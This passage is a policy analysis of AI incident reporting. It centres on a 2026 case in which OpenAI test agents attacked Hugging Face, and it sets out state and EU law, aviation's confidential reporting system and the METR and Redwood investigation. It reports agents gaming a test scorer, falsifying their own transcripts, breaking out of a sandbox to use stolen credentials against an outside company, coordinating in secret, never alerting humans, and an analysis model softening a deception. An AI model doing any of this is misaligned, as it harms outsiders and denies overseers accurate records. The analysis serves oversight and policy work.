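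Later evidence removes much of this doubt. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log is deceptive in any ordinary sense of the word, and developers rely partly on logs to monitor their agents.

OpenAI could still argue otherwise. The Act does not define "deceptive techniques", and the agents were often frank in their reasoning, which OpenAI could read. But an employee who falsifies the accounts has still deceived the company, even if they admit it in a diary the company could read. The faked entries might also have been aimed at whatever scored the test rather than the people supervising it, but this argument is rather weak, because a developer's test is arguably one of its controls.

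**The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** This excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's own controls. For example, a researcher who asks a model to sneak past a monitor, to see whether it can, does not have to report it when the model succeeds. The element has caused some confusion because OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which reads the exclusion too broadly.

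Arnold and Llerena concluded that this element was arguably met because OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether agents would fake their logs or attack a stranger. OpenAI's August report has since strengthened the case by showing that agents had begun leaving notes for one another in May, during training runs that did not involve ExploitGym.

Arnold and Llerena found **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. The ability to hack on its own makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. They also thought this incident, which caused limited financial harm, was far less severe than one that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion in property.

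The later evidence also supports the argument that the risk increased, though less strongly. Hundreds of agents worked together, concealed some of what they did and kept going for days before OpenAI connected them to the attack. Agents that behave this way could do far more damage if they were pursuing something more harmful than the answers to a test. However, these agents sought only the answers, and OpenAI could repair the flaw in the sandbox. The Act does not say what the risk must have increased from, or how anyone should measure it, so a lawyer could reasonably argue either side.

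On the evidence now public, the first two elements of the fourth category are probably met and the third is uncertain. This makes the breach a closer case than it looked in July or than the state has suggested. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports, but OpenAI and METR did not publish their reports until August 26. Afterwards, a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law does not aim to capture all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but it does not explain which element was missing.

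Arnold and Llerena's broader objection still holds despite the new evidence. Outside investigators needed weeks to establish that the agents had faked their logs. If a company has to report only once it knows its model was deceptive, the report will come after the investigation it was supposed to prompt.

Even if OpenAI had been required to report, the state might not have learned much. OpenAI realised on July 20 that its agents were responsible, so a California report would have been due by August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. The four required items would fit in a paragraph, and OpenAI could have provided them all without mentioning the warnings it had in May and June.

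The definition fits the other incidents of 2026 even less well. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's models or the German website that OpenAI's agents took over. The state laws count harm to outsiders only when it involves death, injury or enormous losses, and the fourth category applies only when a model deceives its developer. When Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious software package, the victims were outsiders, and Anthropic could read in the transcripts what the model had done.

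### The same facts under the EU definition

The EU definition depends on the harm caused, so nobody has to show that the agents deceived anyone. The breach does not clearly fit any of the definition's four categories of harm. Nobody died or was injured. Even if Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure, the disruption was not irreversible, because the company rebuilt the affected machines. If the agents exposed personal data, that might breach the EU's data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether customers' or partners' data had been taken in the attack.

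The incident is most likely to qualify as serious harm to property, because the agents took credentials and copied private code. The Act does not specify how much damage is "serious", and Hugging Face has not given a figure for its losses.

The code of practice makes the case for reporting much stronger, because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks. No American state law has a category that matches the event so closely. Under the code, OpenAI would have had until July 25 to send its first report. OpenAI could argue that a voluntary code can set deadlines but cannot widen the definition in the Act, so a cyberattack still has to cause one of the four harms. That is a reasonable legal argument, but an odd one for OpenAI to make because it signed the code.

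A bigger obstacle is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. The model that carried out most of the break-in was for internal research, and OpenAI says it never intended to release it. If that is right, the Act may never apply to that model, however much harm it does. The exclusion would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe.

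So the EU definition fits the attack better than the American one does, but it may not apply to the model. SB 53 does apply to models that a company uses only internally, and the company must state in its report whether the incident involved internal use.

If the breach did qualify, the EU reports would have been much more informative. OpenAI would have had to describe the chain of events, the safeguards that failed and any related near misses it had found. The message board and the June 27 alert would belong in that account. OpenAI published most of this in August, but it chose when to publish and what to leave out.

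### Federal law and pending changes

The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to report incidents like this one. Unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that law does not require the intruder to report it. California's data breach law requires the company that was hacked, not the intruder, to disclose the breach. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach, according to KQED. OpenAI did not say which authorities or when.

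Bills in Congress have focused more on testing than on incidents. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced systems before release. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the Trump administration would prefer a single federal law to differing state laws. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. But Congress could also override the state laws altogether, with no guarantee that the replacement would be as strict.

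California is likely to change its own law sooner. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by late August it was asking the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). At a hearing on October 27, lawmakers promised a package of bills for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on November 18, recommends broader incident reporting and a power to order dangerous models shut down.

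The first of the bills, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), arrived on December 7. It would rewrite SB 53 and lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the same figure the EU uses. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, describes it in *RTFB* (2026) as SB 53 with stronger enforcement and outside evaluators embedded in the companies. The bill also has two sections on critical safety incidents. California's attorney general is co-sponsoring it, but it is only a proposal, and the 2025 definition still applies.

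### How many reports governments have received

No authority appears to have published a count. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Before the state laws took effect, the companies' own procedures were also unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents.

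New York's reporting duty has not started yet, and on the likelier reading of the law, neither has Illinois's. Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of incidents, anonymized and combined. A summary showing few or no incidents will be little evidence of how safe the models are, because the office has already decided that the year's best-known AI break-in fell below its threshold.

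## Thresholds, deadlines and confidentiality in reporting systems

An authority may receive few reports because its threshold is too high or because people who know about failures are keeping quiet. Lowering the threshold solves only the first problem and can make the second worse, because people who expect trouble from reporting will look for reasons why an event does not count. Older industries have dealt with this trade-off for decades, and many proposals for AI borrow from them.

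### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim started with 22 industries in which failures can kill. They kept the nine with public, well-documented reporting systems that take reports from at least two kinds of people or organisations and do not exist mainly for emergencies. The nine are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From the literature on these industries they drew up seven questions for anyone designing a reporting system:

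- Is the goal to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible?
- Who reports, and to whom?
- Does the system cover safety, security or people's rights?
- How close to harm must an event come?
- Is reporting voluntary or mandatory?
- Who knows the reporter's identity?
- What does the recipient do with a report?

Of 30 articles that proposed or discussed reporting systems for AI, only three dealt with all seven of these questions, and 21 did not mention whether reporters would be anonymous.

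Wei and Heim chose industries that already had established reporting systems, so their study can show how these systems differ, but not whether reporting made the industries safer. They also did not weigh the benefits of reporting against its costs.

Their most useful finding is that a reporting system's goal largely determines the rest of its design. Few systems aim both to learn from mistakes and to hold people accountable for them, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them.

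| Choice | Usual answer if the goal is learning | Usual answer if the goal is accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Recipient | A body with no power to punish | A regulator |
| Events | Near misses and flaws as well as harm | Mostly serious harm |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential or removed | Known to the regulator |
| Penalties | Waived or limited | Fines and orders |
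| Afterwards | Shared lessons | Investigation and enforcement |

Some systems combine a duty to report with the removal of names and protection from punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's aviation rules as an example. An industry can also run two reporting systems side by side, as American aviation does.

The main reason to include near misses is that they add many more reports to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A system limited to major harm would have excluded over 99% of those reports.

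Mandatory reporting can also change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite research on US state laws that make companies report data breaches to the attorney general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

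No single group sees every failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. But too many separate channels cause confusion. In the US, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. The US Coast Guard avoids this with a single contact point that forwards each report to the right agency. Such a contact point would also suit victims who cannot tell whose AI agent attacked them.

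### How aviation's confidential system works

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

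The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted reports of such near misses. But it could suspend a pilot's licence, so it asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles safety reports. Anyone can send NASA a report, on a form with a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's staff first pick out reports of crimes and accidents, which the system does not protect, and pass them to the authorities with the names still attached. For all other reports, they can use the strip to contact the reporter for more detail. They then stamp the strip with the time, return it to the reporter without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that might identify someone. If a hazard is urgent, NASA alerts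 the FAA and others after removing the identifying details.

The strip is the reporter's proof of having filed. The FAA cannot use the report to punish anyone, but it may learn of the same event from another source. In that case it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
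3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The pilot reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It has issued roughly 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database of reporters' own accounts, with identifying details removed.

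These accounts are better for explaining why mistakes happen than for measuring how often. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* notes that the agency does not verify the reports. The reports are also not a representative sample, because people choose whether to send them.

### Why protection brings in more reports

Flight crews are usually willing to describe a close call if they feel safe doing so. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that they are alive to report it and that most incidents do not make anyone liable. But a pilot who might lose a licence has good reason to say nothing, especially if nobody else noticed the mistake.

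In 1997, a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of the reports it received. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). In 2001 the Danish parliament changed the law to make reporting mandatory, confidential and free of punishment. A paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes "a clear improvement in reporting" after two years but gives no figure.

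In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers after a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off in 1998 because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The controllers were found partly to blame but not punished. Moxon writes in FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, that controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports.

Neither case is a controlled experiment, and aviation bodies that wanted stronger protection supplied the figures. Still, both falls were large and followed a specific breach of trust. Doctors have similar worries. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court.

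### Where the comparison with AI fails

American railways copied the aviation system, with NASA again collecting the reports. Only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought the system ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that an AI reporting system could also struggle to attract and keep participants. AI developers compete fiercely and guard technical details. Unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but AI developers' staff have almost none. AI failures also affect many industries at once, so no single regulator knows everyone involved.

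AI staff are also more likely to fear their employer than the regulator, whom pilots fear when they report their own mistakes. An AI engineer usually reports something a model did and has no licence to lose, so the FAA's waiver of penalties would not help.

Confidentiality would help, but it is harder to provide for AI reports than for aviation reports. Removing a pilot's name protects the pilot because so many others fly similar aircraft on similar routes. Only a few companies train frontier models, so the details that make a report useful, such as what the model could do and which test was being run, might reveal the company to anyone in the field. Colleagues could then probably guess who had filed the report.

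A confidential channel for AI staff could get around this by publishing lessons months later, or by combining similar cases from several companies. That would work for near misses and recurring flaws, but it would be far too slow for an attack in progress, which needs a named report from the company.

### What should trigger a report

A trigger based on actual harm is the easiest to apply, because people can usually agree on whether somebody was hurt or lost money. But the report then comes after the damage, as it does with most of the categories in the state laws.

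Loss of control can trigger a report sooner, but Arnold and Llerena object that companies and regulators can argue endlessly about what it means. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's agents had permission to use the internet and then attacked a public software project. Whether the institute had lost control of them depends on whether control means limiting which systems agents can access or what they do with that access.

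Arnold and Llerena instead propose requiring a report when an event would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in hacking or biology, and failures of safety or security measures would all count. Loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but it would no longer be necessary. They think a trigger this broad is reasonable as long as the reports are short, and would keep narrower triggers for more burdensome disclosures.

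The Hugging Face break-in clearly meets this standard, since news of it led Anthropic to search its own records. The earlier warnings at OpenAI are a harder case, because the on-call staff who let the test continue on June 27 are unlikely to have thought the government needed to know.

Nuclear regulators rely less on this kind of judgement. American plants must report the failure of certain safety systems even if nothing went wrong as a result. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a 2024 case in which a plant reported that a structure meant to contain radiation had been out of action for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown. A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever an agent reaches a system that its sandbox should have blocked. Events at OpenAI would have triggered this requirement by May 26.

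The best approach is probably to use Arnold and Llerena's test to list such events, and to let a regulator revise the list as people learn which events matter. The list should also cover small failures that keep recurring. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* notes that EU rules for financial companies count computer incidents with the same root cause together, so they can jointly cross the reporting threshold.

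### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that staff at several developers record 1,000 unusual events in a year, and that 40 of them would teach the government something important:

- Five caused serious harm, and three of these also involved a loss of control.
- Fifteen involved a loss of control without serious harm.
- Twenty involved neither, such as a model showing unexpected hacking skill in a test.

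Every trigger also brings in some unimportant reports, and each report takes five hours to review. Under the test based on beliefs about risk, staff fail to recognise six of the important events.

| Trigger | Reports | Important events reported | Important events missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 10 | 5 | 35 | 50 |
| Loss of control | 60 | 18 | 22 | 300 |
| Would change beliefs about risk | 200 | 34 | 6 | 1,000 |

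Using loss of control instead of harm as the reporting trigger reveals 13 additional important events and takes 250 more hours of review, or about 19 hours per event. The broadest trigger reveals another 16, at about 44 hours each, but its total review time is still less than one full-time reviewer's working year.

If companies fear fines and defensively report half of the 960 unimportant events, the total would rise to 514 reports and 2,570 hours of work. The agency could save time by screening reports first. Spending half an hour on each of the original 200 reports and fully reviewing the most promising quarter would take 350 hours, though a hurried screener might discard something important.

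How well the broad trigger works depends on the staff applying it. If they recognised only 15 of the 40 important events, it would find fewer than the loss-of-control trigger and probably cost more. This is another reason to turn it into a list of specific events.

### The 2025 proposal for a national-security regime

Ortega suggests that developers define most of their reportable incidents before anything goes wrong. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document.

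For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training attack the electricity grid. It could support this with an experiment comparing people with and without the model's help. If the developer then discovered someone using the model for coaching on how to attack a substation, the claim would be in doubt, and the developer would have 24 hours to tell a government agency. The agency would coordinate any emergency response needed. It could then investigate the causes, with access to the model, and order all relevant developers to improve their safety procedures.

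This would make companies think about what counts as an incident before they are under pressure, and it would cover near misses. Ortega admits that it would also encourage them to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency check that each document includes broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But people could argue for days about whether an event weakens such a broad claim. Ortega criticises the OECD's definition of a serious hazard for similar vagueness.

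The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have applied to the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. Ortega notes, however, that developers could in principle write these documents for internal models too. Because the same agency would receive reports, investigate and issue orders, companies would have little reason to tell it more than the law required.

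### How quickly to report

The 24-hour deadline has precedents. American laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if certain organisms escape containment, and nuclear plants must report events within one to 24 hours, depending on their severity. Twenty-four hours is enough time to warn people but rarely enough to explain what happened. Anthropic took six days to publish its first explanation in July and still had to withdraw much of it.

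Wei and Heim suggest reporting severe incidents in stages, with a brief notice soon after discovery and the details later. Arnold and Llerena would reserve fast deadlines for the few events that need an emergency response and allow more time for others, including breaches like the one at Hugging Face, so that engineers can concentrate on containment. Their approach is sensible for reports to the government, but the victim of a break-in still needs to know at once.

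### Objections to reporting rules

Companies worry that reports will reveal their secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues say that fear of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. They recommend that standard reports replace free text with categories broad enough to hide the company's identity. But aviation's reports are valuable largely because people explain in their own words what they were thinking. A compromise would be to give the full account to a small number of cleared reviewers and publish only the categories and the lesson. Denmark's experience suggests that the law would have to guarantee this confidentiality, since people who report may not trust a promise that a court or a freedom of information request can override.

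Another objection is that reporting punishes honest companies. Arnold and Llerena agree that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose their failures attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Requiring all companies to report would reduce this disadvantage. Regulators could also waive penalties for what a company promptly reports, while still letting victims sue for harm. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays a similar proposal to separate reporting from liability under the EU AI Act.

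The FAA's four conditions are a good starting point for such a waiver, but the one that withdraws protection for a repeat violation within five years should change. A developer that runs millions of tests may well break a rule more than once in that time, and would then lose the protection just when regulators most needed its reports.

The most serious objection to reporting rules is that they discourage companies from looking for problems. The fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes already makes companies reluctant to keep records, and a reporting duty could make them reluctant to look for incidents as well. If the deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, the company can avoid the deadline by not looking.

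A company can have a strong incentive not to search for old incidents. Suppose an old incident would cost it $1 million in lawsuits and lost business if it became known, and there is a one in ten chance of that happening without a search. Not searching would cost the company $100,000 on average, while finding and reporting the incident would cost the full $1 million. Waiving fines would not reduce these costs, because they come from customers and courts.

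Searching would cost the company less than not searching only if the law added a penalty of more than $9 million for incidents that the company should have found but did not. If the chance of exposure rose to one in two, an extra penalty of just over $1 million would be enough. Protecting whistleblowers and giving outsiders a way to report incidents can therefore reduce the need for very large fines.

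Regulators can also require a minimum level of monitoring, as Arnold and Llerena recommend for risk assessments, so that no company gains by monitoring less than its rivals. The FAA's "should have known" rule also helps, because it starts the ten-day period even for people who avoided finding out. Some companies will search without being required to, as Anthropic did after the July break-ins, although it was under intense public attention at the time.

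The last common objection is that reports will pile up unread. NASA has shown that a well-staffed agency can handle thousands of reports a month, but it employs specialists in every branch of aviation, and few governments have comparable expertise in AI. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports may sit in a state agency with little authority to act on them, and that some state laws restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of models.

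Unread reports also discourage future ones, as the railroads that gave up on their system show. Before lowering its threshold, an agency should therefore hire enough reviewers and plan how to tell the people who filed reports what changed as a result.

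## The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI

An incident report gives an agency the company's version of events, no matter how many reviewers the agency hires. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outsiders examine its agents' records and publish what they found. Wijk and colleagues released their findings on August 26, 2026, the same day OpenAI released its technical report. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its own report, but the investigators did not see that report before it came out.

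The three were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked on the investigation as a contractor for METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

### The terms

On July 29, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
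3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did separate agents collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the period, June 26 to July 13. According to OpenAI, an agent first gained administrator access to the package server on June 26, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. But the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 7.

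METR does not accept payment for such work, so OpenAI paid no fee. OpenAI did give the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000, which they used to analyse the records. This creates less of a conflict of interest than a fee would, because the investigators could not keep any of it. But it meant that OpenAI controlled how much evidence they could analyse in a day. By the third visit, OpenAI had raised their usage limit tenfold.

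OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on a note describing the kind of detail removed. A statement at the top of the report covers any important removals without such a note, and the investigators state that there were none.

The marked removals include details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model, and some figures on the scale of the test. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. The private version had more than 100, so the published version paraphrases many of them. Readers have to trust these paraphrases. The investigators were sometimes unsure what a phrase meant because of the agents' clipped style, and they mark those passages as uncertain.

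### How the account changed over three visits

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board that the agents had built on the package server and from transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. They also talked with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access either. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

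| Visit | Transcripts | Share of relevant activity covered | State of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Roughly 30% | The agents' reasoning and types of message, but not how well they coordinated |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A little over 90% | The agents' joint projects, the risks they took for one another, and the falsified records |

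The investigation was planned as a single two-day visit. OpenAI staff had compiled the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. It had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to fit the board's length limit. The entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files once pieced together. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they did not know how much of the story they had seen.

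On August 3, the investigators asked for a broader set of records but offered to continue with what they had if they could state its limits. OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting the rest would take substantial extra time.

During the second visit, the investigators measured how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 attack messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

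OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the board during the test. This is better than looking for suspicious transcripts because it does not depend on anyone's idea of what the attack looked like. When the investigators repeated their check on another 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely author, leaving one untraced.

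The investigators conclude that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample supports this, since a result this good would come up only about once in 27 tries if the true share were 95%. Because the transcripts have some gaps, they cover only a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

The check cannot reveal agents that never used this board. Some agents also communicated on other parts of the package server, on an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets. The investigators believe these channels carried a small minority of the traffic. But they looked for these channels mostly in the transcripts of agents that had used the main board, so they could have missed a group that communicated only through other channels.

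The additional records changed the team's account as well as adding detail to it. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview about the investigation, Cotra explains that before the third visit the team knew agents were telling one another to hold back or go ahead, but could not tell whether this had any effect or was "some sort of weird play-acting". They had also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, but it was part of the names of two agents. One of these agents had started the board, and the other became its chief organiser. The team learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public would probably have learned much less about how the agents organised themselves, and might not have learned from it that some of the evidence was false.

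### What the agents did and why

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden text, the flag, as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw does not give access to the flag. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began searching the package server for ways to cheat, and some of them noticed traces of other agents.

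Most agents never found the main board, but about 1,200 did, and roughly 700 of those later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within about four hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and an agent with a solvable task confirmed that the method worked. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these flags without checking transcripts. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym, which led them to expect that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to get past that check.

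The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Most of the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked. In July, the common explanation was that they were trying to steal the answers. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* treats the new findings as a correction, since the agents could already produce the answers before they attacked.

The evidence for this motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model read their transcripts and labelled their reasons, often more than one per agent. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in other agents' records. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might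 want another agent's record because it contained a solution, or because it showed how the scorer had judged one. The agents' main interest was probably the scorer, but they still wanted solutions.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it, though some may have done so only briefly. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

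Agents on the board divided up work, handed out assignments and vetoed one another's plans. The chief organiser sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work traceable to it. The coordination was often effective but sometimes absurd. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied.

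Some agents also risked their own tasks to help the others. For example, an agent could set up a script to send information about the scorer to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. The agent gained nothing from this, and a mistake could make it fail its task. Many of these agents had little time left or believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they often gave up less than it appears. But one still had a very large budget when others persuaded it to end its run.

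**Awareness of the rules.** The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were doing something they should not. Agents often acknowledged this, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

These scruples rarely kept an agent out of the attack. One agent refused to join. Another decided not to shut down Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email a researcher about a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email, saying it would manipulate a real person, but that agent had found the login credentials that first got the agents into Hugging Face.

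A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some reasoned that it was not their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone, although Cotra points out that by then they had full internet access and could have sent an email.

Neither OpenAI nor the investigators published the agents' instructions. The investigators report that the agents were clearly told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, which makes it hard to blame the cheating on a vague prompt. But without the wording, readers cannot tell how clearly the instructions ruled out touching other organisations' systems.

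Agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could explain why they accepted assignments so readily. The investigators could not investigate this because the origins of the behaviour were outside the seven questions.

### When the records are false

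Agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. These entries show a different command from the one the agent ran, or a result that the command did not produce. Agents developed the falsification techniques together and shared them on the board.

The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, because the output clearly did not match the command. The agents also had not altered their chains of thought, where they wrote that they were about to falsify something and then that it had worked. Their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding things from people. In one of the clearest examples, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description.

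The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the search that produced it missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified an entry. An earlier search for deception had missed this kind of tampering entirely. Agents also tried to erase or rewrite parts of their transcripts, but the investigators found no case in which this worked before July 13.

The investigators cannot rule out tampering that left no trace. They argue that such tampering would be far more sophisticated than the crude tests they saw, and that they would expect to have found some attempts in between. This is a good argument for the period they studied, since the records show the agents improving their methods step by step. It is weaker for the days that followed. By July 19, agents had administrator access to the machines that ran the package server, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until July 20. The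 investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board in a way that mattered, partly because the agents had little reason to, but had no transcripts from those days to check.

Future investigators will need to compare records that an agent cannot alter all at once, because faking one record is much easier than faking all of them consistently. In this case, an agent's reasoning could contradict the recorded command. Messages on the board also appeared in the transcripts of the agents that read them, and Hugging Face had logs on its own machines.

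Companies can copy each log entry, as soon as it is made, to storage that agents cannot reach. That would stop an agent from altering the entry later, but it would not help if the entry was already false when it was recorded. The program that records an agent's actions therefore also has to run somewhere the agent cannot control, even if the agent breaks out of its sandbox.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate start and end times for each run. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance in a reply from a website. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by around nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to establish the main sequence of events but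 less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first.

### AI agents as investigators

Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). If each had only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and about 65 working years to read 1,300.

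The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which searched the transcripts, labelled what they found and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. People then checked selected passages. The agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

These agents made mistakes that took some time to catch. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

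GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Its summary of the malicious code submission did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first analysis agent may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the board had approved it.

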